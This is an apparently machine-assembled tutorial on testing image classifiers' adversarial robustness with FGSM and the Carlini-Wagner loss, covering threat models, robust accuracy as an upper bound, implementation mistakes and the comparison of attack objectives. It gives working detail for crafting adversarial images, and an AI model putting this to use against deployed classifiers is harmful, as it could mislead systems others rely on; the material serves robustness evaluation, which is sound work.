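# Testing a classifier's adversarial robustness with FGSM and the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack

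## What an attack on a classifier measures

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have known about such images for more than a decade and have proposed many defences, yet Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge neural networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the defended model and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Two attacks often used in these tests are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and an attack built on a loss function due to Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

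People run these tests for different reasons. A spammer or malware author may attack the system, and its owner wants to know beforehand what will happen. Other systems have no attacker but must not fail, and an attack can search directly for faults that random testing would probably miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. The paper also treats robustness as a measure of how far machine perception still differs from human perception, apart from any security concern.

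### Logits, losses and the margin

A classifier takes an image $x$ and returns one of $C$ classes. Inside the network, the last layer gives every class $i$ a real number $z_i$, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities are positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability and the largest logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

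Write $y$ for the correct class. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise in training, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}$$

It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The margin is a simpler quantity:

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

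The difference $m$ is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) uses this sign, and its attacker minimises $m$. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) reverses the subtraction, and its attacker maximises the result. The attack is the same either way, but code that mixes the two conventions will push images deeper into the correct class.

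Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives an image of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The softmax probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.14. The margin, which is the gap between the cat logit and the highest wrong logit, is 2. To cause an error, an attacker has to change the image so that this gap closes, and the highest wrong logit may by then belong to frog instead of dog.

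The loss and the margin usually move together, but only the margin has a fixed threshold at which the answer becomes wrong. With ten classes, a model can be right while giving the correct class a probability barely above 10 per cent, if the other nine share the rest evenly, and the cross-entropy loss is then almost 2.30. It can also be wrong while giving the correct class a probability just under 50 per cent, at a loss just above 0.69. Between those two values, the loss alone does not determine whether the model is right.

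Most attacks on neural networks need the input gradient. In training, an optimiser computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The resulting gradient has one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase or a small decrease in that value raises the loss, and its size shows how steeply.

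### What the attacker may do

FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack change a classifier's inputs but not the trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such attacks evasion attacks, to distinguish them from attacks that tamper with the training data or the model. An evaluation has to specify what the attacker wants, how much the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues call this specification the threat model and point out that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

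An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. An attacker can build an untargeted attack from targeted ones by trying every wrong class and keeping the best result. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard the direct untargeted search as a more efficient but often less accurate version of this procedure. Robust accuracy, defined below, concerns untargeted errors.

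The permitted change needs a number. Write $\delta$ for the change to the image, so that the attacked image is $x + \delta$. The commonest rule limits the L-infinity norm of $\delta$, its largest single entry in absolute value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k| \le \epsilon$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker may change every pixel, but no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, and the result must remain a valid image. Other rules limit the Euclidean length of the change (the L2 norm) or the number of altered pixels (L0). A budget under one rule does not convert into a budget under another, so results under different norms are not directly comparable.

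Most of the classic results come from two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes including cat, ship and truck, and 10,000 of them are for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

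The usual budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Some papers use the 0-to-255 scale and write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, so a reader who confuses the scales will be wrong by a factor of 255. On the same scale, the MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read digits at 0.3, but a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

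The CIFAR-10 setting is old but still widely used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) includes all 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. Of these models, 98 are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

A limit on how much each pixel can change is a crude model of a real adversary, who may be free to rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limit because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands attacks within the limit may still fail under those conditions.

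Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the tested model's own weights and gradients. Few real attackers have these, but NIST explains that assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this when the attacker can see only the target's answers. The attacker sends images to the target, trains a substitute model on the labels it returns, attacks the substitute using the substitute's gradients, and submits the resulting images to the target. This works to the extent that the two models draw similar boundaries between classes.

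Published tables often mix white-box and transfer attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has a "source" column that shows which network each attack was computed on. A is the tested network itself, A′ is an independently trained copy, A_nat is a copy trained only on unaltered images, and B is a different architecture. An FGSM row with source A′ is a transfer result, so it involves a different attacker from a white-box row with source A.

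### Why every measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} m(x_i+\delta,\, y_i) > 0\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image therefore counts as robust only if the margin stays positive under the allowed change that minimizes it. Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. A larger budget $\epsilon$ only adds allowed changes, so it cannot raise robust accuracy.

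Equivalently, an image is robust at budget $\epsilon$ if the smallest change that causes an error is larger than $\epsilon$. A minimum-distance attack, such as the original Carlini-Wagner attack, tries to find that change and measure its size. Most rows in robustness tables come from attacks that fix the budget and count the images still classified correctly.

Nobody can compute the minimum in the formula by brute force. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and under a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number levels. There are therefore up to 17^3,072 permitted images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Sampling does not help much either, since a sample estimates an average and the minimum is a worst case.

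An attack replaces the exact minimum with a single candidate, a permitted image that it finds by searching according to some rule. If the classifier gets the candidate wrong, the original image is not robust, regardless of how the attack found the candidate, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once. If the classifier gets the candidate right, the true minimum may still be below zero somewhere the search did not go, so a failed attack does not show whether the original image is robust.

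Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly and attack A breaks 20 of them, so its accuracy under A is 80 per cent. Attack B breaks 17, including 5 that A did not, so its accuracy under B is 83 per cent. Although B breaks fewer images than A, it lowers the upper bound on the number of robust images from 80 to 75, because 25 different images now have known adversarial examples. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 75.

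This is why Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to combine attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it, instead of reporting the lowest row of the table. The lowest row here is 80, which is five points too high. Adding even a weak attack to the combination can never make the estimate worse, though a second attack almost identical to the first will add little.

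Uesato and colleagues define a model's adversarial risk as its average loss when every input is the worst one permitted. The average loss on the inputs that a particular attack finds can underestimate this risk but cannot overestimate it. They call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack. A low measured risk can therefore result from few adversarial examples or from high obscurity, and the measurement alone is not enough to tell which.

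For some networks, it is possible to prove that no permitted change to a given image causes an error, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner describe proof as a sounder approach than attacks, but a much harder one. Carlini and colleagues add that the proofs available in 2019 mostly required networks designed for the purpose, and that each proof covers only the images it was run on. For other networks, the evaluator has to rely on attacks, which give an upper bound that is more informative when the attacks are stronger.

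### Training against attacks, and the two attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them, and Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples that attack produces. The inner problem is as intractable as the one in the formula for robust accuracy, so training must also use an approximate attack. A model can then reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making adversarial examples hard for that particular attack to find.

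A model exhibits gradient masking when its gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Papernot and colleagues, who introduced the term, cite a nearest-neighbour classifier. It has no gradient to follow, but it often misclassifies adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of itself.

FGSM takes the least computation of any attack that uses the input gradient. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The other attack uses the CW loss, which falls as the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one grows. A confidence parameter, kappa, sets the margin at which the loss stops falling. Projected gradient descent (PGD) minimises this loss in many small steps, bringing the perturbation back within the budget after each. Mądry and colleagues list the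 combination as "CW", and as "CW+" when kappa is 50.

FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack both follow the model's gradients, but they use different losses, and FGSM takes one step while Carlini-Wagner takes many. Running both shows how much of the accuracy that remains after FGSM also survives a long search aimed at the margin. If most of it survives, the evaluator still has to determine whether the model is robust or its gradients don't give either attack a useful search direction.

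## Running the FGSM baseline

FGSM takes little compute, so an evaluator can run it before any longer attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives it by treating the loss near an image as a linear function of the pixel values.

### Why the step follows the sign of the gradient

Write $g$ for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the image $x$, with one entry $g_k$ for each pixel value. For a small change $\delta$,

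$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

The attacker wants the largest possible sum while keeping every $|\delta_k|$ within $\epsilon$. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose the changes independently. Where $g_k$ is positive the best change is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best change is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term equals $\epsilon|g_k|$. The whole step, and the increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts, are therefore

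$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \Delta L \approx \epsilon \sum_k |g_k| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values is the gradient's L1 norm. The size of $g_k$ doesn't affect how far pixel value $k$ moves, because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately. A limit on Euclidean length applies to all the pixel values together, and the best step is then proportional to the gradient.

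Suppose a model takes four input values and has a margin of 0.3 on some input. The gradient of the margin is (0.5, −1, 2, −0.5) and the budget is 0.1. To lower the margin, the attacker moves each value against its gradient entry, by (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The margin falls by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.4, to −0.1, and the model makes an error. If the attacker instead follows the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest entry just meets the budget, the step is (−0.025, 0.05, −0.1, 0.025). The margin then falls by only 0.275, to 0.025, because only one of the four values moves by the full budget.

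FGSM normally uses the cross-entropy loss instead of the margin. With two classes this makes no difference, because the loss equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and its gradient is opposite in direction to the margin's gradient.

The sign step is the best step available on a linear model. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states more generally that FGSM finds the best permitted change if the loss gradient is constant over the whole set of permitted images.

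### The linearity hypothesis and the first results

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM as part of their argument for the linearity hypothesis, the idea that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed this vulnerability to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

In a linear model, the sign step changes the output by $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight, so the change grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, a budget of 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the sign step moves the output by about 0.96. Random signs typically move it by about 0.017, because most of the contributions cancel. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail under a sign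 step of the same size per pixel.

Designers often build neural networks from components that behave almost linearly because these make training easier. The network as a whole is still nonlinear, but if it is close enough to linear, an attack that is exact for linear models should also work on it.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where the method is exact. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On the whole MNIST test set, with the same budget, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the attacked images. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

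On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of FGSM examples at an epsilon of 0.1. That experiment used preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so its epsilon is not a limit on raw pixel values and cannot be compared directly with 8/255. All of these networks are now outdated, and none of them had a defence.

Later work supports the hypothesis in part. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from a test image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 across 1,000 images. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example on such networks, with a change far smaller than the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random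 Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more activation functions.

The proofs concern networks with random weights, and training can destroy the linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even a single filter can make a small convolutional network highly non-linear around an image. They measure linearity by the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed perturbation, averaged over many images. This average is 1 for a linear model and near 0 when the gradients are almost unrelated. An evaluator can compute it to check whether FGSM's linearity assumption holds for the model under test.

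Carlini and Wagner also tested FGSM on the harder task of making the classifier output a chosen class. This targeted version steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. For each image, they searched over epsilon and counted a success if any value produced the chosen class, however large the change to the image. They used 1,000 images from each dataset, including ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

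| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% (any wrong class) | 2% | 0% (least likely class) |

Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack reached every target on all three datasets. FGSM did poorly even with a search over epsilon, because changing epsilon only moves the image along a straight line, apart from the clipping of extreme pixels, and that line may never enter the target's region. FGSM did much better as an untargeted attack, causing an error on every ImageNet image with an average change of 0.004, the same as Carlini and Wagner's attack needed. Robust accuracy counts untargeted errors, so the targeted figure of 2 per cent is a poor guide to how FGSM performs in a robustness table.

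### Settings, and how mistakes show

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, gives working code for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and runs it on an undefended MNIST classifier:

| Epsilon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.12% | 96.05% | 87.43% | 71.08% | 48.59% | 27.18% | 14.11% |

Epsilon must be in the same units as the image. If a model expects pixel values from 0 to 255 and epsilon is 8/255, the image hardly changes and accuracy under attack equals ordinary accuracy. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 8, almost every pixel ends up black or white after clipping and accuracy collapses.

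After the step, the evaluator must clip the pixel values to the valid range. Otherwise, the attack can use images with invalid pixel values, and the measured accuracy may be too low. This matters on MNIST, where much of each image is pure black and a downward step would take those pixels below zero. The L1 formula overestimates the gain because it includes changes that clipping removes.

The largest change to any pixel should equal epsilon, which is worth checking. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) omits the sign function from the FGSM formula. Applied literally to the four-value example, that formula would change the third value by 0.2, twice epsilon. On a network whose gradient entries are far below 1, it would barely change the image.

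Many models normalise their input by subtracting a mean from the pixel values and dividing by a standard deviation. Inkawhich's classifier uses a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so a step of 0.3 taken after normalisation changes pixel values by only 0.092. Judging by the table, accuracy would then be close to 87 per cent instead of 14 per cent, so this mistake alone could make an undefended model look robust.

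The correct procedure is to undo the normalisation, take the FGSM step, clip, and normalise again. The gradient has the same sign for normalised and unnormalised pixel values, because the standard deviation is positive. Clipping the normalised values to between 0 and 1 is a mistake, because it distorts the image even when there is no attack. A run with epsilon set to zero reveals this mistake if the accuracy differs from the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

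Some layers behave differently during training, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. If the evaluator forgets to put the model in evaluation mode, dropout makes ordinary accuracy vary from run to run, and FGSM takes its gradient from a different random network than the one that classifies the attacked image.

A defence that deliberately adds randomness produces the same symptom. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose an automatic check for it. They sample 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image and raise a warning if the loss at those points differs from its original value by an average of 10 per cent or more. They also check for gradients that are exactly zero or that the software cannot compute.

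**Cross-entropy or CW loss.** FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then leaves the pixel unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every image on networks trained with defensive distillation, which made the logits about 100 times larger. When the gradient is zero for every pixel, FGSM returns the original image, so accuracy does not fall.

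A single step on the CW loss quickly tests for this problem, because the gradient of the logit margin does not vanish when the model is very confident. The confidence parameter kappa has no effect here, since the loss is flat only once a wrong class leads by at least kappa. An evaluator who changes the loss should report it, because readers will otherwise assume cross-entropy.

FGSM may fail even after the attacker restores the gradient. Carlini and Wagner note that it still fails on distilled networks when the attacker divides the logits by a constant to restore the gradient, and they could not explain why.

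FGSM adds the sign of the gradient when the loss is cross-entropy, but must subtract it when using the CW loss. With the wrong sign, accuracy stays at its ordinary level or rises.

**True or predicted label.** The formula uses the correct class $y$, which can leak information about that class into the image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that an ImageNet network trained on FGSM images scored 76.6 per cent on ordinary images and 88.7 per cent on FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. They call this label leaking, and think the network learned to recognise the predictable pattern that FGSM adds for each class. They recommend using the model's predicted label instead, or a one-step attack towards some other class.

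When the model is right, the predicted and correct labels are the same, so FGSM produces the same image with either. The choice of label matters only for images the model already gets wrong. For those, the correct label can leak the answer, while the predicted label pushes the image away from a wrong class and may push it into the right one. Inkawhich's code counts these images as errors without attacking them. This is the right way to compute robust accuracy, but it prevents accuracy under attack from exceeding ordinary accuracy, which would be the clearest symptom of leaking. Attacking those images once with the correct label, as a separate check, would reveal any leaking.

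Some versions of FGSM use a random start. They move the image to a random point within the budget, compute the gradient there, take the sign step and bring the result back within the budget. According to *What's in the box?!* (2021), researchers introduced the random start to get around gradient masking in models trained on single-step attacks.

On a linear model, the random start weakens the attack because many pixels end up short of the limit. With a step of size epsilon, the average gain is three quarters of plain FGSM's. In the four-value example, the margin would fall by 0.3 on average, which equals the original margin, so the attack would succeed from some starting points and fail from others. If a random start lowers a model's accuracy well below its accuracy under plain FGSM, the gradient at the original image is probably misleading. Forgetting to bring the result back within the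 budget also lowers accuracy, but then some pixels will have moved by more than epsilon, up to twice as far.

Running FGSM at several values of epsilon takes little more compute than running it at one, and it can reveal faults that a single result would miss. In Inkawhich's sweep, accuracy falls steadily as epsilon grows, as it should. But on an undefended ImageNet network, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM's error rate stayed between about 63 and 69 per cent as epsilon rose from 2/255 to 32/255. Under a one-step attack towards the least likely class, accuracy even rose from 27.2 per cent at 8/255 to 29.5 per cent at 16/255.

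If measured accuracy rises with epsilon, FGSM must have missed errors at the larger epsilon that it found at a smaller one, because true robust accuracy cannot rise as epsilon grows. The evaluator can correct for this by counting an image as broken at a given epsilon if FGSM broke it at that epsilon or any smaller one.

A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of robustness. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that one of its networks stays about as accurate as FGSM's epsilon grows, and treats this as resistance to the attack. An overshooting step could produce the same curve, which is one reason the stronger PGD attack, also run in that work, matters more. Mądry and colleagues cite a clearer case, in which a defence tested only against FGSM had a reported accuracy of 70 per cent at an epsilon of 0.7, even though no classifier can do better than guess once epsilon reaches 0.5.

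### What a low or a high score establishes

Low accuracy under FGSM is enough to show that a classifier is not robust, because an error counts however simple the attack that caused it. Mądry and colleagues' undefended MNIST network classified 99.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly but only 6.4 per cent after FGSM, so its robust accuracy at that perturbation budget is at most 6.4 per cent. This is below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing because the attack pushes the model away from the correct answer.

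Undefended networks often fail after a single gradient step. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the first update of a 20-step PGD attack made a normally trained network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly.

FGSM needs only one gradient per image, while PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs 2,000. This makes it a convenient way to test the evaluation code on an undefended copy of the model, where accuracy should fall sharply. Later attacks should also do at least as well as FGSM, and Carlini and colleagues advise suspecting an error in any iterative attack that does worse than a single step. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) identifies this fault in the original evaluation of the Sabre defence, where accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM.

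High accuracy under FGSM does little to show that a classifier is robust. On Kurakin and colleagues' undefended network, at a budget of 16/255, FGSM produced an error rate of 65 per cent, while an iterative attack towards the least likely class produced one that rounds to 100 per cent. The network still classified about a third of the images correctly under FGSM, but almost none of those images were robust.

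Clipping aside, FGSM tests a single corner of the permitted set, where every pixel value has moved by the full budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, that set has 2^3,072 corners, as well as all the points between them. If the loss curves within the budget, the gradient at the original image can point to the wrong corner. If the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged. A model trained on FGSM images may have learned to resist that one corner and little else. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was never meant to be a strong attack and that many defences stop it almost completely, so they advise against using it as the only attack.

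Recent evaluations still include FGSM, usually as one test among several. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) pairs it with PGD to avoid relying on a single attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test because it requires little compute, but combines the result with other measures into an overall security score.

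## Building the Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to find the smallest change that makes a model output a chosen wrong class. They compared seven objectives before choosing a loss. The complete attack has no perturbation budget, but later evaluators, including Mądry and colleagues, used its loss within a fixed budget.

### The search for the smallest change

Write $t$ for the class the attacker wants. The attack looks for the smallest $\delta$ for which the model outputs $t$ on $x+\delta$ and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient descent cannot use the condition on the output directly, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another and gives no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with an objective $f$, a function that is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs $t$, and minimise

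$$\|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to lowering $f$ relative to keeping the distance small. Suppose an image has one pixel, the distance term for changing it by $\delta$ is $\delta^2$, and $f = \max(2 - 4\delta,\, 0)$, so the model gives the target class once $\delta$ reaches 0.5. If $c$ is 0.1, the total $\delta^2 + c f$ is lowest at $\delta = 0.2$, which is too small a change to produce the target class. The minimum is at $\delta = 2c$ until $c$ reaches 0.25, and it stays at 0.5 for any larger $c$.

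An excessive $c$ does no harm in this toy case, but on a real network it can make the search settle on a needlessly distant example, because the first steps follow whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found that, on MNIST with their final objective, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. It always succeeded when $c$ was above 1, but the examples were further from the original image.

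Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds, using a modified binary search that raises $c$ after a failure and lowers it after a success. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting distance was within 5 per cent of the best that any $c$ gave, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

To keep pixel values valid, the attack optimises a new variable $w$ instead of the pixels:

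$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a valid image. Carlini and Wagner also tried clipping the pixels after each step, which can disturb optimisers that use momentum. A third method puts the clipping inside $f$, but a pixel pushed past its limit then has a zero gradient and may never return to the valid range.

The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples, but Adam got there much faster. The whole L2 attack minimises

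$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c\, f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

and can repeat the search from random points no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The L-infinity norm needs different treatment because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient of the norm pushes back only on the first, the second overtakes it, and the search swings between the two. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

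$$c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The paper prints $\delta_i$ without the absolute value, which would leave downward changes unpenalised. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever the search brings all the changes below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise, it stops. Reducing $\tau$ from 1 to 0.013 takes about 41 reductions. The L-infinity attack starts with a very low $c$ and doubles it after each failure.

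On undefended networks with a random target, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average L-infinity distance was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, well inside the usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 (about 0.031). In Carlini and Wagner's results for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, an iterated version of FGSM needed a smaller average change than their attack, about 0.008 against about 0.009, although they write that their attacks found closer examples than earlier ones on every dataset.

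Finding such small changes takes far more computation than FGSM, and library versions often shorten the search. To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, runs 50 steps by default with $c$ fixed at 1 and, according to its documentation, omits the binary search to save time.

Its published code also sets $w$ to minus infinity for a pure black pixel. The gradient there is zero, so the pixel never changes. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, so the attack can't change most of the image. High accuracy against such an implementation is weak evidence of robustness.

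Rounding can also undo a very small change. An image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, while the attack works with continuous values, so an adversarial example may stop working once saved. Carlini and Wagner round every result before checking whether it succeeds, and where rounding makes the example worse, they adjust pixel values one at a time to repair it.

### Seven candidate objectives

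Carlini and Wagner tested each objective on 1,000 random instances, with each of the three methods of keeping pixels valid. They print the MNIST results and report the same ranking on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results with the tanh variable. Here $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $(a)^+$ means $\max(a, 0)$, and softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of $(a)^+$. The distances are averages over successful attacks only.

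| Objective | Formula as printed | Random target: L2 distance | Random target: success | Hardest target: L2 distance | Hardest target: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $1 - \text{cross-entropy}_t$ | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t)^+$ | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
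| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2p_t - 2)$ | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t)^+$ | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

Among the objectives that always succeeded, $f_6$ gave the shortest distances, and it became the Carlini-Wagner loss. The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less. With clipping after each step, $f_6$ had an average distance of 3.41 for random targets, slightly shorter than with tanh.

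$f_2$ differs from $f_6$ only in using probabilities instead of logits, yet it failed on more than half of the random targets. Many models apply the softmax before returning their output, so an evaluator who computes the CW loss on that output is using $f_2$ by mistake.

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, $f_1$, the worst performer, although $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ failed far more often. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25 per cent larger than those of $f_6$ for random targets. Carlini and Wagner attribute this difference to the constant $c$.

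A small move away from the original image lowers the total loss only if $c$ times the decrease in $f$ exceeds the increase in distance, so $c$ must be larger than $1/\|\nabla f\|$. For $f_1$, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search, around a million, is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the end, and the distance term has little influence just when it should guide the search. The same happens with $f_4$, for which the average $c$ was $10^6$. The target's logit, however, changes almost linearly along the path to the adversarial example, so $f_6$ has a fairly steady slope and one value of $c$ works for the whole search.

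The printed formulas make this explanation harder to apply to $f_1$. As printed, $f_1$ falls when the target becomes less likely, which is the wrong direction, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. $f_5$ did almost as well as $f_6$, and if the intended formula was $-\log(2p_t)$, then $f_5$ is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant.

That would make sense, because the gradient of $-\log p_t$ is large when the target is improbable. By contrast, the correct class's cross-entropy, which untargeted attacks such as FGSM use, has a tiny gradient at the original image. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy in a targeted attack.

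### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

The final loss adds a confidence parameter, $\kappa$, which is 0 throughout this section. With that setting, the targeted loss is $f_6$:

$$f_{\text{targeted}} = \max\!\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

Carlini and Wagner's paper considers only targeted attacks. The untargeted form replaces the target with the correct class $y$ and reverses the subtraction:

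$$f_{\text{untargeted}} = \max\!\left(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; 0\right) = \max(m,\, 0)$$

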